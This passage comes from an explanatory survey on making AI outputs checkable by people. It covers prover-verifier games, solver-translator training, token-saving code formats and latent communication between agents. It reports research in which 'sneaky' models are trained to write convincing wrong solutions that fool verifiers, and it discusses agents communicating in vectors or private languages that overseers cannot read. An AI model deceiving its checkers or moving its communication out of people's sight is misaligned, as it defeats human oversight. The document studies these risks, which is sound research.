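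### Simpler rules that did as well

The evolved rules seemed to share one idea, which Herrmann and Pallez turned into a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a free in some bin, use the best fit.
2. Otherwise, choose among the bins that would have at least about b free, using first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They chose the thresholds by trying many combinations, which took a few minutes on a laptop. On average, the best versions slightly outperformed FunSearch's rules on the distributions that those rules were evolved for:

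| Sizes | a | b | Bins used, compared with FunSearch's rule | Compared with best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5 | 24 | 0.71% fewer | 2.71% fewer |
| Weibull | 1 | 21 | 0.12% fewer | 3.39% fewer |

The gain over FunSearch is small, especially for Weibull sizes. The bigger advantage is that people can adapt the rule. In their talk *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (2025), Herrmann and Pallez suggested setting a to a third of the smallest item size and b to one more than the smallest size. For items from 20 to 100, this gives about 7 and 21, the same thresholds they had found in FunSearch's uniform rule.

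The simple rule has the same weakness as the evolved ones when there are few items. In the worst case, it uses capacity/(capacity − b) times as many bins as necessary, which is 27% too many for the Weibull version.

### How the rules did on other problems

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested three FunSearch rules and two EoH rules against five hand-designed ones. The 6,064 test problems came from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Best fit came first overall. FunSearch's uniform rule came second, although it didn't win outright on any dataset. The Weibull rule came last on every dataset, with an average excess of 113.21%, against 5.85% for best fit. On 5,000-item problems like those it was evolved for, its excess was 0.69%, against 4.14% for best fit.

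The uniform rule's code suggests why it held up better. When bins hold thousands of units, a gap of 21 is tiny, so the rule behaves much like first fit, losing its advantage but doing little harm. The Weibull rule's three lines make it much harder to tell how badly that rule would do elsewhere.

Sim and colleagues also tuned the numbers in the evolved rules. This changed the rules' overall results by 2.5% or less, and the researchers suggest that the rules are so specialised that no amount of tuning would fix them. But they tuned the rules on problems like those used in the original training, so the test doesn't show whether retuning a rule for each new dataset would help. Herrmann and Pallez did choose new thresholds for each distribution, which partly explains why their rules carried over so well.

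### What readable notation provided

The two sides partly use different standards. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared programs with lists of numbers, and even the Weibull rule is an improvement on a list of numbers. Herrmann and Pallez asked whether someone who looked at the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit, and concluded that this was not possible for the Weibull and EoH rules. They also found no later work that built on FunSearch's bin-packing rules, in contrast to the cap set results.

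The cap set symmetry was easier to use because it was exact. A computer could confirm that the set had this symmetry, and the larger sets it led to are valid whether or not anyone understands the scoring function. An idea about bin packing is harder to confirm because its value depends on which items arrive.

Herrmann and Pallez's claim that analysing the Weibull rule was no different from analysing a black box seems a little too strong. They could see from the code that the rule prefers exact fits, and the last line led them to compare it with worst fit. They could find the uniform rule's unused conditions just by reading it. Sim and colleagues could test the rules widely because the code was published and easy to run.

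The requirement to produce code gave outsiders something they could run, take apart and criticise, but it didn't ensure that experts could explain the result or predict where it would fail. A stricter constraint might have helped more. Requiring each bin's score to depend only on that bin and the item would have ruled out the Weibull rule's last line, but it would have allowed EoH's rule, which is still hard to explain. A limit of two thresholds would have been more effective, apparently without making performance worse.

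However, Herrmann and Pallez found their simple rule only after studying the evolved ones, and they acknowledge that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped. For a problem like this, a team could run the search without the strict limit, then look for a simpler rule that does as well and use that one.

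## Training language models to give solutions that people can check

FunSearch's bin-packing rules had to be written as code, but the search scored them almost entirely on how few bins they used. A more direct way to get solutions that readers can check is to reward a model for producing them. Researchers at OpenAI tried this with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

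Developers often improve such models with reinforcement learning. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school mathematics with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct.

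Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions to be "legible", by which they meant checkable. The solutions didn't have to show how the model had actually reached its answer.

### How the prover-verifier game works

A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the prover. Depending on its instructions, the prover takes either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or a sneaky role, in which it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

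The game aims for two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

A verifier is unsound if it accepts everything and incomplete if it rejects everything. Real models can only approximate soundness and completeness.

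Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The researchers know the true answers, so they can label each solution.
2. The prover trains against this verifier, playing each role about half the time.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's right ones.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, reset both models to their original weights, and start the next round.

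In step 2, the prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. Its reward depends on how far each solution's score is above the batch average (v in the table):

| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | +v | −v |
| Incorrect, above-average score | −v | +v |
| Average score or below | −1 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of the verifier's score, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart by style, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

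With the reward in the table, the sneaky solutions became more subtle. An early one, about a lemonade seller, included speculation about pressure from the seller's relatives. A later one was about two flatmates who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A $50 gallon covers 400 square feet, so they need 2.875 gallons and must buy three, at $75 each. The sneaky solution set out these steps clearly but gave 1,150/400 as 3.25, so the flatmates bought four gallons and paid $100 each. The verifier also became harder to fool, and in later rounds the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

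The results depended on the gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. Training went well when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the two models were the same size, the prover was accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust. The researchers hadn't tuned the training for each size, so these limits are rough. But if something similar holds for people, the method could stop working once models are sufficiently more capable than their readers.

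### The test on school mathematics

The experiment used a standard set of grade-school word problems plus 100,000 synthetic ones. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier had about 1/1,000 of the prover's computing power. Before the game began, both had light training on math solutions written by people.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training. Each person had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions were correct. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

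Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracy results only in charts. Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the accuracy as 80% after correctness-only training and 60% after the game, which its designers call checkability training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that checkability training achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. Together, these figures imply that the model's accuracy was about 40% before training.

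| Model | Problems solved | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | about 40% | well |
| After correctness-only training | 80% | with nearly twice as many errors |
| After checkability training | 60% | about as well as at the start |

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. This surprised the researchers, because the training had used only a small model as the reader.

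There is less evidence that people also find the later sneaky solutions harder to spot. A pilot study with ten judges suggested this, but the judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The same pilot tested a simpler method, which rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score and had no helpful or sneaky roles. This method made the verifier more robust but didn't clearly help people.

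The main test measured one narrow kind of checking. Judges chose "true" or "false" and didn't have to point to a mistake, so some may have rejected a wrong solution for a bad reason. The test also doesn't show how well the judges would have done with ten minutes and a calculator.

### How large the legibility tax is

The legibility tax here is 20 percentage points (80% minus 60%), which means the model got twice as many problems wrong. The name comes from Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which describes several drawbacks of making AI systems behave as people want, including lost performance and the researchers' time and computing power required. Checkability training has both drawbacks, since it lowers accuracy and needs a second model and several rounds. Leike warns that such drawbacks discourage companies in competitive markets from adopting these methods.

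Whether the tax is worth paying depends on what the reviewer does with the solutions. Suppose that people misjudge 15% of solutions from the checkable model and 30% from the correctness-only model, whether the solutions are right or wrong. The 15% is only an illustration, but the doubling roughly matches the experiment. For every 100 problems, the results would be:

| Outcome | Correctness-only model | Checkable model |
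|---|---|---|
| Correct solution accepted | 56 | 51 |
| Correct solution rejected | 24 | 9 |
| Wrong solution accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong solution rejected | 14 | 34 |

The same number of wrong solutions gets past people with either model, because people are twice as likely to miss a mistake by the correctness-only model, but it makes half as many. The checkable model's advantage is that people make far fewer wrong judgements overall and reject fewer good solutions.

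The real comparison is probably somewhat better for the checkable model. In the experiment, training only for correctness hurt people's judgement most on problems the model often got wrong, which are the ones where checking matters. Checkability would also matter more if a model were deliberately hiding mistakes.

The 20-point figure may overstate the accuracy lost by training for legibility. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so rewarding clear explanations may have interfered with its problem-solving. Kirchner and colleagues also note that stopping correctness-only training earlier would have given a less accurate but more readable model, although they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover.

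The figure is also specific to models from 2024. Today's leading models solve almost all problems of this kind, so a 20-point loss on them is unlikely. A loss could still appear on problems that are hard for current models, but this experiment doesn't show how large it would be.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested reducing the tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn its rough work into a clear solution. They thought this might also be safer, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee built a version in February 2026. The method resembles the advice at the end of the previous section, to search freely for a good rule and then look for a simpler one.

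A solver was first trained only for correctness. A translator then received the problem and the solver's work, and had to write a clear solution that kept the solver's final answer. The game again had a verifier and a sneaky role. The sneaky translator saw the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

The translator wrote four versions of each solution, and the verifier scored them. After rescaling the scores so that the average was zero, Kim and Lee gave the faithful translator these rewards:

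| Faithful translator's solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answer differs from the solver's | −2 |
| Same answer, average score or below | −2 |
| Same answer, above-average score, solver was right | the score |
| Same answer, above-average score, solver was wrong | minus the score |

The last row is meant to stop the translator from making wrong answers convincing, but it only partly does so. If the solver is wrong, the translator still loses 2 points for a below-average score, so it does best by scoring just above average. It gains nothing by writing something that the verifier would clearly reject.

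The results were good on accuracy. The solver and translator started from Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the verifier had 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, they scored:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lowered accuracy by only about one problem in 1,024, while the ordinary game scored 34.7 points below the solver. That gap may exaggerate the benefit of separating the two jobs, because the prover in this version of the ordinary game had no scratch space to use before writing its solution. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its low score. They also changed parts of the original method to speed it up, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's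 scores.

They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They report that the translations became shorter and better structured, and give samples. So the experiment shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but it does not measure how much more legible the translations became.

### What makes a translation faithful

Kim and Lee prove what the game would achieve with ideal players. The verifier first commits to a way of scoring solutions, and the translators respond with whatever earns them the most reward. At any equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts that translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution. Conversely, any players with these properties are at an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues had proved a similar result for the original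 game.

These proofs offer limited protection. They assume that the prover or translator can produce any text and that the verifier can be perfect, but the practical method uses a small verifier that makes mistakes. They also count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so a perfect verifier could ignore the reasoning and check only the last line. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that the steps are valid.

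"Faithful" is defined in the same way. The translator's answer matched the solver's on 99.8% of test problems, but this doesn't measure whether the translator kept the solver's reasoning. It was instructed to keep the reasoning, but its reward didn't depend on whether it did.

One of the published samples shows the problem. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total, which is 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator wrote that 42 books were borrowed yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the final addition, which the solver's work had included. The sneaky translator wrote essentially the same two steps and gave the answer as 126.

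The only real difference between the faithful solution and the sneaky one was the last line. A reader who checked each written step would find no mistake in either, so they would have to notice the missing step to tell which answer was right. A missing step is easy to notice in a problem about library books but could be very hard to notice in a long argument.

Whether a translation must follow the solver's reasoning depends on its purpose. If someone only wants to know that an answer is right, a valid new argument is as good as the original. If they want to know why the model chose that answer, or whether it was hiding something, a convincing new argument could mislead them.

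For software, it is safest to run the translation itself, so that readers see the code in use. If the obscure original runs instead, tests can compare the two versions on many inputs, and a computer-checked proof could show that they always agree.

### Steering models towards readable code

Another method changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, worked on three features of code: the number of comments, the quality of names, and cyclomatic complexity. For each feature, they did the following:

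1. They gave the model pairs of programs, one with better comments, names or structure than the other.
2. They recorded how the model's internal numerical state differed between the two, and found the main direction of this difference.
3. They added a chosen amount of that direction to the model's internal state whenever it ran.

They made the three directions perpendicular to each other so that, for example, asking for more comments would interfere less with the naming. Users can then adjust each feature separately. At settings that Gao and colleagues give as good compromises, the loss of correctness was small:

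| Model | Loss of correctness |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion parameters | 0.79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 0.95% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 0.28% |

Stronger steering reduced correctness further on all three models.

The researchers tested correctness with multiple-choice questions, in which the model had to pick the right solution to a short Python problem, so the 0.79% figure doesn't measure how often programs written by the models failed. They measured readability mostly by asking the model whether code had enough comments, good names or low complexity. They also found that steering made the model more likely to generate the readable version of a program, but they didn't run newly generated programs or ask people to read them.

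The researchers also derived a mathematical bound on correctness. In its simplest form, it is:

```
P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + kδ²))
```

P₀ and P are the chances of a correct answer before and after steering, δ is how far steering shifts the model's final internal state, and k is a constant that depends on the question. The bound is an upper limit on correctness, although Gao and colleagues present it as a limit on the damage. It implies that stronger steering must eventually reduce correctness, but the loss could be larger than the bound implies.

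The choice of features is another weakness. Cyclomatic complexity is a poor guide to which code people find hard, and students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment understood code less well when comments made up a larger share of it. A model could score better on all three features without its code becoming easier to review.

### From short problems to large programs

School mathematics suits the prover-verifier game because each problem has one known answer. A large program usually has no such answer, so developers would have to use tests instead. The helpful prover would then earn a reward for any program that passed the tests and convinced the verifier. If the tests missed a bug, training could lead the helpful prover to make the bug look reasonable, which only the sneaky prover is supposed to do.

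Length also affects how easily people can check a solution. A solution to a school problem fits on a page with everything the reader needs to check it, but a function in a large program may look correct and still fail because of something in another file. Kirchner and colleagues hoped to extend their method to code but tested it only on the word problems.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides some evidence from harder problems. The researchers collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning that 12 models wrote for competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave weaker models the first part of each piece and measured how often this led them to the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of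 the 12 for how much its reasoning helped, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first. So more accurate models don't automatically write reasoning that weaker models can use, though some do. The study didn't test whether people could use the reasoning.

A small verifier can also do fairly well against a stronger model on hard questions. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether to accept them. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. But they didn't train Sonnet to exploit Haiku's weaknesses. In the OpenAI experiment, that kind of training soon produced wrong solutions that the first verifiers accepted.

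For code, the measured loss of correctness depends heavily on the test. Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code in *Beyond Passing Tests* and repeated some of the methods on current models. One method had the model revise its code until an automatic analyser found fewer problems. On a popular set of short programming tasks, this reduced the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points. On newer contest problems, which the models could not have seen in training, none of the methods Kadam tried had a clear effect on correctness. The loss on the short tasks may therefore have come largely from revisions that broke solutions the models already knew.

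The benefit was also uncertain, because the analyser found fewer problems in the revised code but a language model judging its quality rated it lower for every model tested. Simply asking for high-quality code increased the number of maintainability problems the analyser found. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality besides the one they aimed to improve, so most could not have shown whether a gain in readability made the code slower or less secure.

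Large programs also change over time. Kadam cites SlopCodeBench, a test in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure got worse. Agents instructed to write good code started with better code, but it then deteriorated just as fast. To keep such a program readable, a team would have to spend effort on it at every change, and a one-off measurement on a short function doesn't include that effort.

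## Source layouts, schemas and agent messages designed for models

Layout is the easiest part of a program to keep readable, because software can tidy it automatically. But the spaces and line breaks that show people a program's structure add to the tokens a language model reads and writes. Tokens are short pieces of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each one takes computation, and companies usually charge for their models by the token.

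Here is one step of the weekday function, rewritten in the language Java:

```java
if (month < 3) {
    year = year - 1;
}
```

This version does exactly the same thing:

```java
if(month<3){year=year-1;}
```

### Removing layout from code

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens layout uses and whether models need it in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*. They gave ten models 1,317 programs with a piece missing from the middle, once with standard layout and once without any optional spaces, indentation or line breaks. They then tested the completed programs. The table shows averages over the ten models.

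| Language | Input tokens saved | Passed with layout | Passed without layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 34.9% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| C++ | 31.1% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| C# | 25.3% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Python | 6.5% | 61.2% | 61.6% |

Accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop for any model in any language was 4.2 percentage points, and no drop was statistically significant. Python saves little because its grammar requires indentation and line breaks.

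The savings are probably smaller in practice. Pan and colleagues found that removing layout from 100,000 ordinary source files per language saved 14.7% of tokens in Java, about 13% in C++ and C#, and 4.0% in Python. With the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the savings on the test programs were at least twice as large.

Models also kept writing code with normal layout even when their input had none, so output tokens fell by only 2.5%. Output matters more for cost, since OpenAI charged four times as much for each output token as for each input token on GPT-4o, one of the models tested. A detailed instruction to leave out layout cut GPT-4o's output by 27.2% on average. Its accuracy held up in Java, C++ and C# but fell from 71.5% to 59.7% in Python. Given the same instruction, Gemini 1.5 also removed spaces that the grammar needs, writing `staticbool` for `static bool`,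 and its accuracy in C# fell from 76.4% to 4.4%. Further training on just 50 examples cut Gemini's Java output by 35.9% without a significant loss of accuracy.

All ten models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. People can get the savings and still read the code by using a converter that Pan and colleagues built. It strips the layout before the code goes to a model and puts a standard layout back afterwards, in about 76 milliseconds per program. The restored program has the same structure as the original, but an automatic formatter can't recover the blank lines a programmer used to separate ideas.

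### A grammar made for models

Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) went further in *AI Coders Are Among Us* by changing Python's grammar. Their version, SimPy, adds 78 new tokens. For instance, one token replaces the keyword that begins a function, and SimPy drops the brackets around the function's inputs and the colon after them. It also turns line breaks and indentation into single tokens, or drops them where the next token makes them unnecessary.

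Every SimPy program corresponds to exactly one Python program structure, so a converter can translate between the two by fixed rules. Sun and colleagues converted Python programs to SimPy and back, and only the spacing changed.

SimPy reduced token counts by 8.6% to 34.7%, depending on the tokenizer. The reduction was largest with older tokenizers that handle code inefficiently. With GPT-4's tokenizer, it was 10.4%.

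Models had to learn the new grammar, and their results depended on how they were trained. Sun and colleagues trained three small models on Python, on SimPy, or on Python followed by SimPy. The table gives the percentage of 164 programming problems that each solved within ten attempts.

| Model | Python only | SimPy only | Python, then SimPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 7.3 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| TinyLlama | 13.4 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
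| Pythia | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

The models that learned Python before SimPy did at least as well as those trained only on Python, but they also had about twice as much training, and the biggest gain was three problems. When the SimPy stage used only a tenth of the files, TinyLlama solved 3.7% of the problems. A developer would therefore need a lot of extra training to save perhaps a tenth of the tokens, and nobody has shown that a large modern model would keep its accuracy.

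### Why names matter to models

Shortening or scrambling names would save tokens as well, but models use names much as people do, to work out what code is for. *When Names Disappear* (2025) replaced the names in programs and changed nothing else. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper and described how a player wins. Without them, it described the code line by line and missed what the program was for. Models also became worse at predicting programs' output, even though the names don't affect it.

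Names can mislead models too. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) asked models to find known algorithms in code. With random names, the models missed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the real examples, but a larger share of their reported matches were correct. One possible reason is that the random names replaced misleading ones, such as "sort" for a function that did something else. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier work in which misleading names did more harm than random ones.

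This affects whether anyone can recover names after removing them. A model can suggest new names for scrambled code, but *Poisoned Identifiers* found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong names when they sounded plausible. Such names could leave a reader worse off than no names at all, as with the misleading `cpu_residual` in Google's scheduling rule. The safe way to shorten names is to keep a list of the originals so a program can restore them exactly.

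### Whether code that suits people also suits models

Several studies suggest that well-structured code helps both people and models. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to reorganise 5,000 Python programs from programming competitions without changing what the programs did. Models were more likely to preserve the behaviour of programs that scored well on CodeHealth, a quality metric designed around human comprehension.

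*Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), from the same line of research, found that less healthy code generally takes more input tokens, even among programs with the same number of lines. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports a similar link for 465 sets of agent-written changes.

Borg and Tornhill both work at CodeScene, which sells the metric. The studies show associations, so they don't prove that cleaning up a program would make models handle it better. Hard problems might lead to both messy code and more mistakes. An outside study cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* used a different metric and found correlations that varied from model to model.

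Still, these results make it less likely that models would benefit from code that people can't follow. Layout seems to be an exception because it repeats information that brackets and keywords already give. Names and structure carry information that a model would otherwise have to work out.

### What a programming language for agents would need

In *A Language For Agents*, Armin Ronacher (2026), who created the Flask web framework, argues that agents need new languages, but the features he recommends would mostly make code more explicit. He points out that many languages save typing by leaving things out. For example, a programmer may not have to write whether a value is a number or text, because an editor can work it out and display it. An agent often reads the file without that editor, and so does a person reviewing a change on a web page.

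Ronacher's main recommendations are:

- **Explicit types and dependencies:** a function should state what kinds of values it uses, and whether it needs something from outside such as the current time or a database.
- **Names that a text search can find:** in the language Go, code usually writes `context.Context` instead of just `Context`, which shows where the item comes from.
- **Local reasoning:** an agent often has only a few files loaded, so it should be able to understand one part of a program without reading the rest.
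- **Brackets instead of indentation:** agents often get indentation wrong when they make small edits to Python.
- **Simple tools:** ideally, one command would tell the agent whether the program is valid.

A human reviewer would welcome most of these, except perhaps the brackets. Ronacher suggests that longer code could be worthwhile if it is less ambiguous to review, which is the opposite of SimPy's approach. The evidence is mostly personal experience, but Ronacher proposes testing it by counting how many edits and attempts agents need for the same task in different languages.

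In *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, the programmer Mark Seemann (2026) considers the more radical idea that models might skip programming languages and write machine code directly. Seemann replies that besides being readable to humans, languages let the same program run on different machines, and some rule out whole classes of error before the program runs. Seemann would give a language for AI as many automatic checks as possible, even ones that human programmers find inconvenient, so its code might be easier to check than Python but harder to read.

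### Forcing output into a fixed format

Programs often need a model's answer in a fixed structure. A common choice is JSON, a text format that labels each value with a name. An appointment that follows the clinic's schema might look like this:

```json
{"patient_id": 4821, "start": "2026-12-10T09:30", "minutes": 30}
```

A developer can simply ask for this format, but the model may make mistakes. Constrained decoding prevents them as the model writes:

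1. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
2. Software works out which of those tokens the schema allows at that point.
3. It sets the probability of the others to zero, and picks from what remains.

For instance, if the schema limits appointments to 120 minutes and the model has written `12`, the only digit it can add is `0`. The finished message always fits the schema, but its content may still be wrong. The model could book 30 minutes for a patient who needs an hour.

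*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared free text with several ways of getting structured answers. Strict formats could reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks but could help when the model had to choose from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on a medical diagnosis test when it had to answer in JSON, possibly because the format kept it to valid choices.

One likely reason for the loss is that models reason by writing. If a schema has no field for working, or puts the answer before the working, the model has to answer before it has reasoned. Developers can easily fix this by changing the schema. In a reply called *Say What You Mean* (2024), Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes software for constrained output, argued that the original comparison had used weaker prompts for the structured answers. In Kurt's own tests with better prompts, structured output did slightly better than free text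 on the same kinds of reasoning task. The company has an interest in that result, but the disagreement suggests that the loss depends heavily on how developers write the prompt and schema.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* also tested a method in which the model answers in ordinary text, then converts the answer to the required format. Accuracy was nearly the same as for free text, although the small Llama 3 8B model sometimes made errors in the conversion. Kim and Lee's solver and translator divide the work in a similar way.

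Schemas usually help human readers because the field names explain the values. They also make it safe to send shorter messages. If two systems drop the field names and send only `4821, 2026-12-10T09:30, 30`, anyone with the schema can restore the names mechanically.

### Message formats that agents negotiate

AI agents that work together usually send each other messages in ordinary language. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of the alternatives, notes that the transcript also serves as an audit log and helps people find faults. But one model has to write each message token by token, and another has to read it.

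Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, introduced Agora, a system in which agents agree on cheaper formats for messages that they send often. In one example, an agent that manages guided tours in London regularly asks another for the weather:

1. At first, the agents exchange ordinary sentences.
2. As the cost mounts up, they negotiate a format. The request will contain a location and a date, and the reply will give the temperature, the rainfall and one of four weather conditions.
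3. They write this down in a "protocol document", in plain text.
4. Each agent writes a short program to handle its side, so later requests don't need a language model.
5. Each message includes a code calculated from the document's text (a hash), which identifies the exact version in use.

If a program fails or an unusual request comes up, the agents go back to ordinary language.

Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043, while each exchange in ordinary language cost about $0.020, so the new format paid for itself by the third use. Marro and colleagues also ran a network of 100 agents that did tasks such as booking hotels and ordering food. A thousand requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in ordinary language. They don't report whether the agents completed the requests equally well.

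Agora's messages remain readable. A weather request is `{"location": "London, UK", "date": "2024-09-27"}`, and a person can look up the document that explains it. The hash identifies the document the agents were supposed to follow, but someone would have to test or read their programs to check whether they follow it.

It is harder to see what a whole network is doing. To deliver a meal, one agent contacted a restaurant agent, which contacted a delivery service, which checked the traffic. Each knew only about its own exchanges. A person could read every document and still have to piece together how one order led to the next.

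Agents can also drift into a private language without agreeing to. In 2017, Facebook researchers trained two bots to bargain over items such as books and hats. When the bots practised against each other, they began repeating words in ways that made no sense in English, which the training didn't reward them for using well. It rewarded them for good deals. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training. Many news stories wrongly claimed that Facebook had panicked and shut the bots down.

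### Messages made of numbers

In some newer systems, agents communicate without words. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and transforms it layer by layer. The model also keeps a key-value cache, a store of numbers that represents everything it has read or produced so far. One agent can pass these numbers directly to another.

Liu explains that vectors are attractive because each has room for more than 40,000 bits of information, while choosing a single token conveys at most about 15 to 17. A vector could represent the alternatives that the model considered and their estimated probabilities, which are lost when the model outputs a single word. But the receiver doesn't necessarily use this extra information.

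Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system of this kind called LatentMAS. In one version, four copies of the same model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds its final vector back in as the next input, after an adjustment that makes the vector resemble a normal input. It does this up to 80 times.
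2. The planner's whole cache goes to the critic, which adds it to the front of its own.
3. The critic and refiner do the same in turn.
4. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer in words.

No extra training is needed. The table compares LatentMAS with four agents that exchange text, using the 14-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen3.

| Test | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, LatentMAS | Output tokens, text | Output tokens, LatentMAS | Speed-up |
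|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 93.8% | 95.2% | 3,324 | 644 | 1.9× |
| Medical exam | 80.3% | 80.7% | 3,444 | 1,841 | 2.9× |
| Programming | 81.1% | 86.5% | 5,934 | 2,042 | 3.2× |
| Competition mathematics (2024) | 63.3% | 66.7% | 32,092 | 10,593 | 4.0× |

Across all the tests of this version, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate than the text agents, used 70.8% fewer output tokens and ran four times as fast. In another version, several specialists work separately and a summariser combines their results. There, LatentMAS was 4.6% more accurate, used 83.7% fewer tokens and ran 4.3 times as fast. The paper's headline figure of 14.6% higher accuracy is a comparison with a single model, so it doesn't show the benefit of replacing text.

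The savings in time and tokens are large, but the gains in accuracy are small and uneven. On the competition test, which has only 30 problems, the difference is one problem. Zou and colleagues also tried letting agents think in vectors but send text, which cut accuracy on school mathematics from 93.8% to 85.5% with a smaller Qwen3 model. This drop is weak evidence that readable messages reduce accuracy, because each agent could pass on only its last 128 tokens, and agents that both thought and communicated in ordinary text scored 92.3%.

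### Whether the receiver uses the message

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested what LatentMAS's messages contribute by swapping them. The final agent received either the cache for its own question or the cache for a different one. If it relied on what the other agents had worked out, the wrong cache should have hurt. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3:

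| Test | Right message | Message about another question |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| School science | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Medical exam | 75.2% | 74.8% |

The wrong message did almost no harm, but on the medical exam, replacing the whole message with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. The model therefore benefited from receiving a normal-looking cache, even one about something else. Across three sizes of Qwen3, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a benefit from the right message as large as the 2.8-point gain over text that LatentMAS had reported. With Mistral-Nemo, a model from another family, they found no benefit but couldn't rule out one that large.

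The final agent could see the question in all of these tests, so it didn't need help. Cheng and colleagues therefore created a task it couldn't do alone. One agent saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the other agent, the receiver, had to say which name went with a given word. The researchers tested LatentMAS and two similar systems on this task. The table shows how often the receiver was right. Guessing would give 25%.

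| System | Message with the facts | Message with irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 24% |
| KVComm, which sends only some layers | 32% | 24% |
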